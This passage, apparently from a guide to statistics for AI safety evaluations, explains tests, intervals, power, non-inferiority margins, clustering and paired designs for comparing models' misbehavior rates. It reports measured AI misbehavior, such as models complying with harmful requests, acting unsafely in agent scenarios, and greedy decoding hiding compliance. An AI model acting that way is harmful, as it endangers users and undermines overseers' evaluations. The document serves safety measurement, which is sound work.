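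In 1945 George Barnard proposed an unconditional test, meaning one that doesn't fix the total number of incidents. It ranks every possible table by how strongly it suggests a difference. Then, for each rate the two models might share, from 0 to 100%, it adds up the probabilities of all tables ranked at least as high as the observed one. The p-value is the largest of these sums. R. D. Boschloo's version, from 1970, ranks the tables by their Fisher p-values. According to Fay and Hunsberger, Boschloo's test is always at least as powerful as Fisher's.

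The gain can be small when misbehavior is rare. For 5 incidents against 0 in 1,000 runs each, Fisher's p-value is 0.062, and Boschloo's is only slightly lower. Boschloo's test has to account for every possible shared rate, including rates near 50%, where Fisher's test is barely conservative. Restricting the search to shared rates that are plausible given the data, and adding a small penalty for the restriction, lowers the p-value to about 0.04. An unconditional test that ranks tables by the observed difference divided by its standard error gives about 0.03. The same counts can be significant under one test and not another, so a developer should choose the test before seeing the results.

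The simpler mid-p method counts half the probability of the observed table, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. For 5 against 0, this halves the p-value to 0.031. Mid-p doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and true rate, in which it typically stayed within that limit 90–95% of the time. They consider it a good approximation to the more powerful unconditional tests when a strict guarantee isn't vital. Mid-p is therefore a reasonable default for routine comparisons between model generations, while Fisher's test suits public claims that someone is likely to dispute.

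A p-value that barely crosses the significance threshold deserves little weight. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, one unconditional test comparing 5 successes in 9 trials with 7 in 7 gives a p-value of 0.0496. Adding one trial to the second group raises the p-value to 0.051 if the trial is a success and to 0.172 if it is a failure.

### Intervals for the difference and the ratio

A p-value doesn't show how large an improvement might be. Robert Newcombe's interval for the difference between two rates combines the Wilson intervals for each model. In the example, these run from 0.47% to 1.70% for the older model and from 0.05% to 0.73% for the newer one. The improvement is smallest if the older model's true rate is near the bottom of its interval and the newer model's is near the top. Both are unlikely to happen at once, so the distances combine as the sides of a right triangle do, by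 squaring, adding and taking the square root:

lower end = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper end = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the older and newer models' observed rates, d is p₁ − p₂, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of each Wilson interval. The observed rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.5 points.

Newcombe compared eleven methods, and his own had better coverage than the simple ones. But *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* notes that he mainly studied groups of 5 to 50 and included no exact methods, so his results give weaker support for using his interval on thousands of runs with a few incidents. In the example, the interval excludes zero, while Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.065. Readers should treat a result like this as borderline.

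The coin-toss method also gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates. The newer model produced 2 of the 11 incidents, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for that share is 2.3% to 51.8%. With equal numbers of runs, a share of s corresponds to a ratio of s/(1 − s), so the interval for the ratio of the newer model's rate to the older one's is 0.02 to 1.07. A less cautious interval, which adds half an incident to each count and then applies a calculation like Wilson's, is about 0.07 to 0.97, so the newer model's rate could be as low as a fourteenth of the older one's or almost the same. *Compbdt*, which describes software for comparing medical tests, cites a study of 73 intervals for a ratio that found this kind performed best.

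The difference between two rates is useful for estimating harm. In a million conversations, halving a rate of 20% prevents 100,000 incidents, while halving a rate of 0.2% prevents 1,000. The ratio is more useful for applying a result to a different set of scenarios. If a developer adds so many irrelevant scenarios that only a tenth of the runs offer an opportunity to misbehave, both models' rates and their difference fall tenfold, but the ratio stays the same, provided the added runs contain no incidents and the judge reports none by mistake.

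A ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. In a drug trial that Fay and Hunsberger discuss, 67 of 69 treated patients cleared a parasite, compared with 10 of 63 untreated ones. Treated patients were about 6 times as likely to recover, but untreated patients were 29 times as likely to stay infected. A model whose misbehavior rate falls from 2% to 1% is half as likely to misbehave, but only 1% more likely to behave well. When neither model misbehaves, the observed ratio is undefined, while the observed difference is zero. A system card should therefore give both models' counts so that readers can calculate whichever quantity they need.

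### Overlapping intervals and standard-error bars

Many readers compare models by checking whether their error bars overlap, but the bars can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 runs and a newer one in 14. Their 95% Wilson intervals overlap, at 2.1% to 4.3% and 0.8% to 2.3%, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02.

The overlap is misleading because the uncertainties of two independent estimates partly cancel. If both estimates have error bars of ±1 point, the error bar of their difference is ±√2, or about ±1.41 points, rather than ±2. Two estimates between 1.41 and 2 points apart are therefore significantly different even though their bars overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes several informal polls in which a large majority of scientists got such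 a case wrong.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this mistake among 25 common misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, but they also give two safe rules. If the two 95% intervals don't overlap, the p-value for the difference is below 0.05. If one interval contains the other model's estimate, the p-value is above 0.05. Any other case requires running the test. Both rules require the intervals and the test to use the same assumptions, so they hold only roughly for rare events.

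Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing for a difference at the 5% level. When the standard errors are equal, intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. In *Contrasting Diversity Values*, MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013) simulated pairs of samples from 48 lognormal distributions and found that 84% intervals come closest to a 5% test. A developer who wants readers to compare models by eye could draw 84% intervals, but the rule assumes that the two standard errors are similar and is unreliable for counts near zero.

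Standard-error bars cause the opposite mistake. They extend one standard error either side of the estimate, so they are about half as wide as 95% intervals and contain the true rate only about 68% of the time. If one model misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 runs and another in 20 of 1,000, their bars cover 2.46% to 3.54% and 1.56% to 2.44%. The bars don't overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.20. According to *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, two estimates with about the same standard error need to be roughly three standard errors apart to differ significantly.

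Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI developers who draw error bars at all nearly always draw standard errors, often without labeling them. He notes that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, labels its bars as 95% intervals. Anthropic's audit results for Opus 5 also include 95% intervals. Readers should assume that unlabeled bars show one standard error, and double their length to get an approximate 95% interval.

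### How many runs a comparison needs

To plan a comparison, a developer chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and the power with which to detect it. For rates p₁ and p₂ and n runs per model, the standard error of the difference is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

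n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Older model's true rate | Newer model's true rate | Runs per model for 80% power | Expected incidents, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | 40 and 20 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | about 235,000 | 47 and 24 |

Detecting a doubling takes as many runs as detecting a halving between the same two rates. Fisher's test needs 8–10% more runs than the table shows. A developer needs about 70 incidents in total to detect a halving reliably, whatever the starting rate, and it takes more runs to collect them when the behavior is rare.

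Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 had about 3,200 investigations per model. If the investigations are independent and the judge makes no errors, an audit of this size has 80% power to detect a halving of the misbehavior rate only when the older model misbehaves in at least about 1.5% of them. Larger improvements take far fewer runs to detect. A fall from 2% to 0.2% takes about 520 runs per model, compared with 2,300 for a fall from 2% to 1%.

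Two well-planned tests of the same real difference often disagree on whether it is significant. Greenland and colleagues point out that if two independent studies each have 80% power and the effect is real, both will be significant 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one will be, which people tend to read as a conflict. If a developer and an outside evaluator disagree in this way about a new model, they should compare the sizes of their observed differences before looking for an error.

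Power is useful for planning but adds nothing once the results are in. Some researchers calculate power from the observed difference to explain a nonsignificant result, but Greenland and colleagues note that this power is only the p-value in another form. The interval for the difference shows which improvements and regressions are compatible with the data.

### Why significant results exaggerate

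If a test has low power, a real difference reaches significance only when chance makes it look larger than it is. In the earlier example of a rate halved from 0.2% to 0.1%, with 1,500 runs per model, the result is significant only if the older model has at least 6 incidents when the newer one has none, at least 8 when it has one, and more still when it has two or more. This happens in about 2% of comparisons.

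For a result to be significant, the two models must be at least 6 incidents apart, which is 0.4 percentage points in 1,500 runs. The true difference is 0.1 points, so every significant result exaggerates it at least fourfold. In most of these results the newer model has no incidents, so the developer appears to have eliminated a behavior that it only halved. About one in a hundred significant results would wrongly favor the older model.

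Higher power reduces the exaggeration. Significant results overstate the true difference by about 41% on average when power is 50%, and by about 13% when it is 80%. The same bias arises when a developer tests many behaviors and highlights the largest improvements. The developer can avoid this bias by testing the highlighted behaviors again with new runs and reporting only the new estimates, whatever they turn out to be.

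### Showing that a new model is no worse

A nonsignificant increase in the misbehavior rate does not establish that a new model is at least as safe as the old one, which developers often want to claim. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 2 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 6 of 1,000. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.29, but Newcombe's interval for the change in rate runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. The exact interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from about 0.5 to 30.

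A developer is also more likely to find "no significant increase" with fewer runs. One who makes too few runs to see six incidents can never find a significant regression, however much worse the new model is. More elaborate tests have the same limitation. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) shuffles outputs between two conditions, such as two versions of a model, to test whether the observed difference in meaning could be due to chance. The paper cautions that failing to find a shift doesn't mean the two conditions produce identical distributions of text.

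A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof, so the developer must show that the new model isn't appreciably worse than the old one. Medical researchers use it to compare a cheaper or gentler treatment with the standard one. The developer first chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in the misbehavior rate that would still count as no worse. The starting assumption is that the new model is worse by at least this margin, and the developer may reject it only if the upper confidence limit for the increase is below the margin. This limit is usually one-sided, with 95% or 97.5% confidence, because only an increase matters.

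For example, suppose that both models have a true rate of 1% and that the developer will tolerate an increase of 0.5 percentage points. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the threshold of 1.96 in the earlier formula becomes 1.645, and the margin takes the place of the difference:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 4,900 runs per model

Each model should then have about 49 incidents. If the old model has exactly 49, the new one passes with up to 56, because at 56 the upper limit on the increase is just under 0.5 points. A stricter one-sided 2.5% test takes about 6,200 runs.

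If the new model never misbehaves during testing, the rule of three allows far fewer runs. After 600 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.5%, so its rate can't plausibly exceed the old model's by more than 0.5 points, whatever the old rate is. But if the old rate is 0.1%, a margin of 0.5 points would allow the new model to misbehave six times as often. For rare and serious behaviors, a ratio makes more sense as the margin. If the two models' true rates are equal, ruling out a doubling takes about 26 expected incidents per model, or 26,000 runs each at a rate of 0.1%.

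The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model will pass if the margin is wide enough. The choice of test also matters, because some tests can give contradictory results at different margins. Fay and Hunsberger describe a set of medical data for which one recommended exact test gives a p-value of 0.0226 with a margin of 2.5 points and 0.0240 with a margin of 2.6. The p-value should not rise when the margin widens, because the claim being tested is weaker. To avoid this contradiction, they recommend tests that rank the possible tables independently of the margin.

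*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a model's behavior has changed by more than a chosen tolerance. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets repeatedly that the two models' scores differ. If the change is within the tolerance, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can check after every batch of prompts and raise an alarm as soon as the total reaches $20. The auditor assumes that the change is acceptable until the data contradict this, which protects the developer from false accusations. However, the new model may still be worse even if the test never raises an alarm, so adding a tolerance does not by itself make a test suitable for proving safety.

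Richter and colleagues needed only hundreds of prompts to detect changes in the toxicity of small open models after fine-tuning them to remove their safety training. Even for the least altered versions, nearly 80% of tests detected the change within 2,000 samples. Every response gets a toxicity score, so every prompt provides some information. But if a behavior appears once in 1,000 runs, a few hundred prompts would usually produce no incidents from either model.

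### When a missed regression costs more than a false alarm

If two models are equally safe, a test with a 5% threshold and 80% power raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the new model is worse by the amount the test was designed to detect, the test misses the difference 20% of the time. Greenland and colleagues point out that any test with a 5% threshold and less than 95% power favors the assumption of no difference. They also recommend a one-sided test for one-sided questions, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one. Whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor is also a one-sided question.

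The main argument for a looser threshold is that false alarms are often cheap. A developer who wrongly suspects a regression spends some money on further testing, while one who misses a real regression may release a more dangerous model. Suppose the misbehavior rate has doubled from 1% to 2% and the developer has run each model 1,000 times. A one-sided test with a 2.5% threshold detects the regression about 45% of the time, while a 20% threshold raises this to about 84%.

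The looser threshold also raises the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 20%, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common regressions are. If missing a doubling is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the looser threshold is better on average when more than about 4% of comparisons involve a doubling. Developers change a great deal between model generations, so doublings are probably more common than that for behaviors that training is likely to affect, though they may be rarer for behaviors that no recent model has shown.

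Another objection is that false alarms accumulate. With 30 behaviors and a 20% threshold, a new model that is no worse on any of them would trigger about six alarms, before any correction for the number of tests. A safety team that investigates six false alarms at every release may start to dismiss real ones. A loose threshold also can't make up for a lack of data. If neither model misbehaves in any run, no threshold will reveal a regression, and only more runs or better scenarios will help.

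Testing in two stages avoids many of these false alarms. In the doubling example, the developer could flag any behavior that crosses the 20% threshold, run each model another 1,000 times, and confirm the regression only if the new runs also cross that threshold. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 4% and still detects about 71% of doublings, compared with 45% for a single test at 2.5%. When there is no regression, only a fifth of comparisons need the additional runs. Claims of improvement should still meet the 5% threshold, because a looser one would let developers advertise more safety gains that are due to chance.

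## Repeated runs, sampling temperature and shared scenarios

Fisher's test and the usual sample-size formula assume that all runs are independent. Real evaluations seldom meet this assumption, because developers run the same scenario several times, write many scenarios from one original, and give both models the same list. Repeats and near-copies make one model's rate less certain than it would be with the same number of independent runs. Using the same list for both models usually makes the difference between their rates more certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the standard statistical methods for such data to language models, and its formulas are a good starting point for misbehavior rates too.

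### How a model chooses its words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, based on all the text so far. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, describe how software turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

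T is the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before each draw.

Suppose a reply to a harmful request begins with either "Sorry" or "Sure", with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 84% and 16%. Raising it above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

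At any temperature above zero, a model can refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. Each scenario therefore has its own misbehavior probability, which is 30% in this example if the first word determines whether the model complies.

### Variation between and within scenarios

Suppose a developer runs S scenarios K times each, and the model misbehaves with probability pᵢ in scenario i. The share of those K runs that go wrong differs from pᵢ by chance, with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all scenarios is the within-scenario variance, W. The probabilities also differ from one scenario to the next, and the variance of pᵢ is the between-scenario variance, B. If the developer drew the scenarios independently, averaging over S of them divides both contributions by S:

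variance of the estimated rate = B/S + W/(S × K)

Adding scenarios shrinks both parts of the variance, but repeating the same scenarios shrinks only the part that contains W. In an example from Miller, every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. In this example, running each scenario twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

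If a claim is only about these exact scenarios, their selection adds no uncertainty and B drops out. Longjohn and colleagues calculate this narrower kind of uncertainty, and acknowledge that it limits what one can conclude about other prompts. Miller instead treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population. A claim that a new model is less prone to sabotage extends beyond the developer's list of scenarios, so it needs the wider interval that includes B. Even that interval covers only further scenarios of the same kind.

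An interval computed from reruns alone can be misleadingly narrow. *LPG* (2026), a paper on guardrail models, which check text against a safety policy, reports 95% intervals computed from the spread across 15 runs on 100 examples from each of two datasets. One model's verdicts hardly ever changed between runs, so its intervals have almost no width. If such a model were right on 90 of 100 examples, its accuracy on new examples of the same kind would still be uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

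### What repeated runs are worth

Two runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. Their correlation is ρ = B/(B + W). Since B + W equals p(1 − p), the variance of a single run when the overall rate is p, the formula becomes:

variance of the estimated rate = p(1 − p)/(S × K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The part before the second multiplication sign is the variance of S × K independent runs. The factor 1 + (K − 1)ρ is the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 15 times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 8, so the 1,500 runs have an effective sample size of about 188, compared with 100 if each scenario were run once.

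| Runs of each of 100 scenarios | Total runs | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 357 | 167 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 625 | 188 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 917 | 198 |

The effective sample size never exceeds S/ρ, however many runs the developer adds. With 100 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 200. But if the claim is only about these 100 scenarios, the 1,500 runs give as precise an estimate as 3,000 independent runs would, because the developer fixed the number of runs per scenario instead of leaving it to chance.

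A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for rare misbehavior. If 2% of scenarios trigger the behavior in half of their runs and the others never do, the overall rate is 1% and ρ is about 0.5. If 10% of scenarios trigger it in a tenth of their runs, the overall rate is still 1%, but ρ is only 0.09. When few scenarios trigger a behavior, ρ is roughly the misbehavior rate within those scenarios. Studying behavior that a model shows reliably in unusual situations therefore requires many scenarios, while repeated runs are useful for behavior that could occur in any scenario.

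Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 runs about 1,600 scenarios only twice each, which avoids most of the precision loss from repeating scenarios. Even if the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, its 3,200 investigations would give as much precision as about 2,100 independent ones.

Running each scenario more than once still makes sense when scenarios are expensive to write. If a new scenario costs as much as c runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from running each scenario about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) times. With ρ = 0.5 and c = 25, that is five times.

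### Clustered standard errors

A developer who has seen enough incidents doesn't need to guess ρ. The clustered standard error, which Miller took from the social sciences, lets the data show how strongly the runs of a scenario resemble each other. For each scenario, one subtracts the overall average from every run's score and adds up the results. One then squares these scenario totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of runs:

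clustered standard error = √(sum of squared scenario totals) / number of runs

Suppose 100 scenarios are run 15 times each and produce 15 incidents in total, a rate of 1%. The ordinary standard error is 0.26 percentage points, regardless of which scenarios the incidents occurred in. If they occurred in 15 different scenarios, the clustered standard error is 0.24 points, close to the ordinary one. If they all occurred in one scenario, the clustered standard error is 1.0 points, the same as for 1 incident in 100 independent runs.

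Miller computed both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. On MGSM, in which the same math problems appear in several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it was 3.05 times as large. A ratio of 3.05 means a design effect (the ratio squared) of about 9, so nine DROP questions provided about as much information as one independent question.

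Like the Wald interval, the clustered formula relies on a normal curve, so it fails when only a few scenarios produce incidents. A safer method is to count the scenarios with at least one incident and calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for their share, which the overall misbehavior rate can't exceed. If one of 100 scenarios produced all 15 incidents in 1,500 runs, the upper limit would be 5.4%, whereas treating the runs as independent would give about 1.6%.

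The same caution applies to the rule of three. A developer who runs 100 scenarios 30 times each without an incident has 3,000 clean runs, which would put the upper bound at 0.1% if the runs were independent. But even if 3% of similar scenarios triggered the behavior nearly every time, the developer's 100 could have included none of them by chance. The upper bound for similar scenarios is therefore 3%, unless the developer has other reasons to think that the correlation ρ is low, since the clean runs can't be used to estimate it.

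### Resampling by scenario

The bootstrap needs a similar correction. The developer draws whole scenarios, or whole groups of related scenarios, at random and keeps all the runs in each, rather than drawing individual runs.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, used this method on a safety test for AI agents. They took records of agents using tools and cut each one off just before a risky decision. They then wrote variants, for example by removing human oversight or increasing the number of people affected, and made pairs of scenarios in which only one left a safe way to do what the user asked. This produced 1,249 test items from 152 original records, or about eight per record. Twenty models each supplied the next step, and a panel of three AI judges decided whether it was safe.

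Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 26.8% of the items with no safe way to comply and in 7.0% of the others, a difference of 19.8 points. To estimate the uncertainty, Shang and colleagues drew original records at random 10,000 times, included all the items from each record they drew, and recalculated the difference. The 95% interval runs from 14.3 to 25.6 points. Treating the items as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 15.8 to 23.8. The gap between the two widths implies a design effect of about 2 for this comparison, so the 1,249 items carry about as much information as 630 independent ones. All 20 models had a difference clearly above zero, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion here, but it could easily reverse a conclusion about a difference of one or two points.

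A larger test set can contain even more repetition. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 English prompts into 216,486 harmful and harmless ones in 60 languages, or about 1,080 for each original. If responses to two prompts derived from the same original had a correlation of 0.05, the whole set would give no more precision than 4,000 independent prompts. The extra prompts are useful for finding which languages and phrasings cause problems, but they can't replace original prompts on other subjects.

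### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes greedy decoding as the de facto standard in many safety evaluations, and as the setting in which models often look most robust. Greedy decoding is appealing because repeated runs mostly agree, which makes the results look exact, but that agreement doesn't show how a model would behave in other scenarios.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature can turn variance between runs of the same scenario into variance between scenarios. In his example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) rounds each one to 0 or 100%, which raises the between-scenario variance from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per scenario, the total variance is 1/4 at either a temperature of 1 or zero. The developer could reduce it by running each scenario again at a temperature of 1, but further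 runs at zero would have almost no effect.

Greedy decoding can also change the measured misbehavior rate. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it complies with a harmful request, and that word is "Sure" 30% of the time and "Sorry" 70% of the time. With greedy decoding, the model will always refuse. A developer could test a thousand such scenarios, record no incidents and release a model that complies in 30% of runs when people use it at a temperature of 1. The error can also go the other way. If "Sure" has a probability of 40% and three different refusal openings have 20% each, greedy decoding will always produce compliance, although the model would refuse in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1.

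Longjohn and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, it refused 98 of them. They then sampled 50 responses to each request at a temperature of 1 and estimated that only about 94 of the requests had a refusal probability above 95%.

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process many requests together in batches, and the size of the batch or the type of chip can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. Shang and colleagues asked each of their judges for the same verdicts three times at temperature zero, and all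 three answers agreed in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the question.

A developer should therefore test a model at the temperature people will use. If two model generations normally run at different temperatures, testing each at its own setting compares them as people use them. Testing both at the same setting helps show whether the model or the temperature caused a difference in misbehavior rates.

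### How much refusals vary between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation in four small open models. He gave each model 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random draws) at each temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. An AI judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five responses at the same temperature did not all get the same label.

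| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to the judge and probably to rounding on the graphics chips. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 came from the judge alone. The percentages depend on the number of seeds. A prompt that gets a different label in 5% of runs has a 23% chance of showing a change in five runs and a 40% chance in ten.

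He concludes that testing each prompt once is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. This is right for claims about a particular prompt, since a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1 matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. But a developer who wants the average rate over 876 prompts can run each one once without biasing the result, because prompts that look safer than they are by chance offset, on average, those that look less safe. Replacing each prompt's results with the majority verdict would be worse, since a prompt that fails 30% of the time would then count as safe.

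Individual outcomes can change a lot between runs while the overall rate stays nearly constant. *PASTABench* (2026), which tests how well models monitor other agents for unsafe behavior, reports eight runs of seven open-weight models on 1,139 agent records at a temperature of 0.7. Most of its measures had a standard deviation below one percentage point across the runs, and the highest was 1.22 points. Many individual answers could still have changed from run to run. If one record in five were a coin toss and the rest never changed, the standard deviation would be only about 0.7 points, because the coin tosses would mostly cancel out over so many records.

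Differences between runs cancel out less in small categories. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) divides 155 agent tests into 30 risk categories, an average of about five per category. Over three runs, the number of successful attacks was identical in 16 categories and varied by at most one in 27 categories, including those 16. But one attack changes the rate in a five-test category by 20 percentage points, so a chart of rates by category could show large swings. The paper sensibly treats its category results as rough patterns and gives the exact counts.

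The effect of temperature on the overall rate is less consistent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. That is an increase of more than a third from zero to 1, so a developer who tested two generations of a model at different temperatures could mistake the effect of temperature for a change in the model. In Larsen's experiment, however, models complied least often at a temperature of 1. He suggests that their answers may have become less coherent rather than safer. His models are far smaller than frontier models, which may not vary by the same amount or in the same direction.

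### Where to spend further runs

Longjohn and colleagues estimate each prompt's refusal probability separately, updating a Jeffreys prior with the responses to that prompt. They can then sample from the updated distributions for all prompts to calculate the uncertainty of any summary, such as the average refusal rate, the lowest refusal probability or the number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95%. In their test of GPT-4o mini, the lowest probability was close to zero, so there was at least one harmful request that the model almost never refused, which the average alone would not have shown.

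The count of prompts above a threshold is harder to interpret. After 10 refusals in 10 responses, the method gives a 70% probability that the true refusal probability exceeds 95%, and after 50 in 50, it gives 98%. Even if GPT-4o mini had refused each of 98 requests in all 50 responses, the expected number above the threshold would be only about 96. So roughly half of the gap between 98 and 94 may come from remaining uncertainty rather than from failures that greedy decoding missed.

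They also tested whether a developer can save money by choosing which prompt to run next. Their algorithm picks the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty of the count, samples a response to it, updates its distribution and repeats. They simulated this 1,000 times, with an average of 50 responses per prompt, and compared it with going through the prompts in turn. When the task was to find prompts on which a judge preferred one model's answers to another's at least 75% of the time, the algorithm reduced the uncertainty faster. Its estimate settled after about 35 responses per prompt, while the estimate from going through the prompts in turn was still changing at 50.

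The algorithm had no clear advantage for refusals. The model refused nearly every request nearly every time, so most prompts looked equally worth checking. Results for rare misbehavior are usually just as uniform, so until an incident occurs, a developer has little reason to rerun one scenario instead of another. Rerunning a scenario after an incident shows whether the model misbehaves there reliably or did so by a fluke, which helps the developer fix the problem.

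Such extra runs can badly distort the overall rate if the developer pools them with the rest. Suppose that one of 100 scenarios fails half the time and the others never do, so that the true rate is 0.5%. Ten runs of each scenario produce about 5 incidents in 1,000 runs. If the developer then runs the failing scenario another 1,000 times, the pooled rate rises to about 25%. Calculating a rate for each scenario and averaging the 100 rates avoids this error.

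### Giving both models the same scenarios

Differences in difficulty between scenarios add uncertainty to each model's rate, but much of that uncertainty cancels out of the comparison when both models run the same scenarios. Suppose an older and a newer model each run the same 500 scenarios once. The older model misbehaves in 60 and the newer one in 48, and both misbehave in 42 of the same scenarios.

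| | Newer model misbehaved | Newer model did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model misbehaved | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Older model did not | 6 | 434 | 440 |
| Total | 48 | 452 | 500 |

An unpaired test comparing 60 in 500 with 48 in 500 gives a p-value of 0.22. McNemar's test ignores the 42 scenarios in which both models misbehaved and the 434 in which neither did, because these don't favor either model. In the other 24 scenarios only one model misbehaved, the first in 18 and the second in 6. The test treats each of these 24 as a fair coin toss, much as Fisher's test does with rare incidents. A split at least this uneven has a probability of 0.02, so the same data show a significant improvement.

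The paired interval for the improvement is about 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with −1.4 to 6.2 for the unpaired one. Without pairing, the developer would need about four times as many scenarios to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two models' outcomes are correlated. When the outcomes have similar variances, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, where r is the correlation. In this example r is 0.76, so about a quarter of the variance remains. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller says pairing removes a third of the variance, but by his formula it removes half. His estimate that 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of three points should therefore be about 727. He rightly describes pairing as a free gain in precision, since two models nearly always find some of the same questions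 hard.

With one run per scenario, r can't be very high unless outcomes are almost fixed. Even two copies of the same model won't misbehave in exactly the same runs, and the correlation between their outcomes is only ρ. Repeated runs reduce this noise, so they are more useful for comparing models than for measuring one model's rate. The variance of the paired difference is

(D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / S

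where W₁ and W₂ are the two models' within-scenario variances and D is the variance, across scenarios, of the true change from one model to the other. If the newer model's probability changed by the same amount in every scenario, D would be zero and enough runs could make the comparison as precise as the developer liked.

Suppose that 2% of scenarios trigger a behavior in half of the older model's runs and a quarter of the newer model's, so that the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. With one run per scenario from each model, the developer needs about 3,100 shared scenarios for 80% power to detect the drop. With ten runs per scenario from each model, about 660 shared scenarios are enough. If the models were tested on separate lists, again with ten runs per scenario, each list would need about 2,200 scenarios. These figures are rough because only about 13 of the 660 scenarios would trigger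 the behavior.

McNemar's test does not apply directly when each scenario is run several times. The developer should instead calculate the difference between the two models' rates in each scenario and treat these differences as the data. If groups of scenarios share an origin, as in *AURA-Eval*, the developer can resample the origins, keeping both models' results for each origin together.

Pairing also works in an automated audit, where both models get the same scenario description but the investigator's messages differ. The correlation between the two models' results will be weaker because the conversations diverge, but the comparison remains valid.

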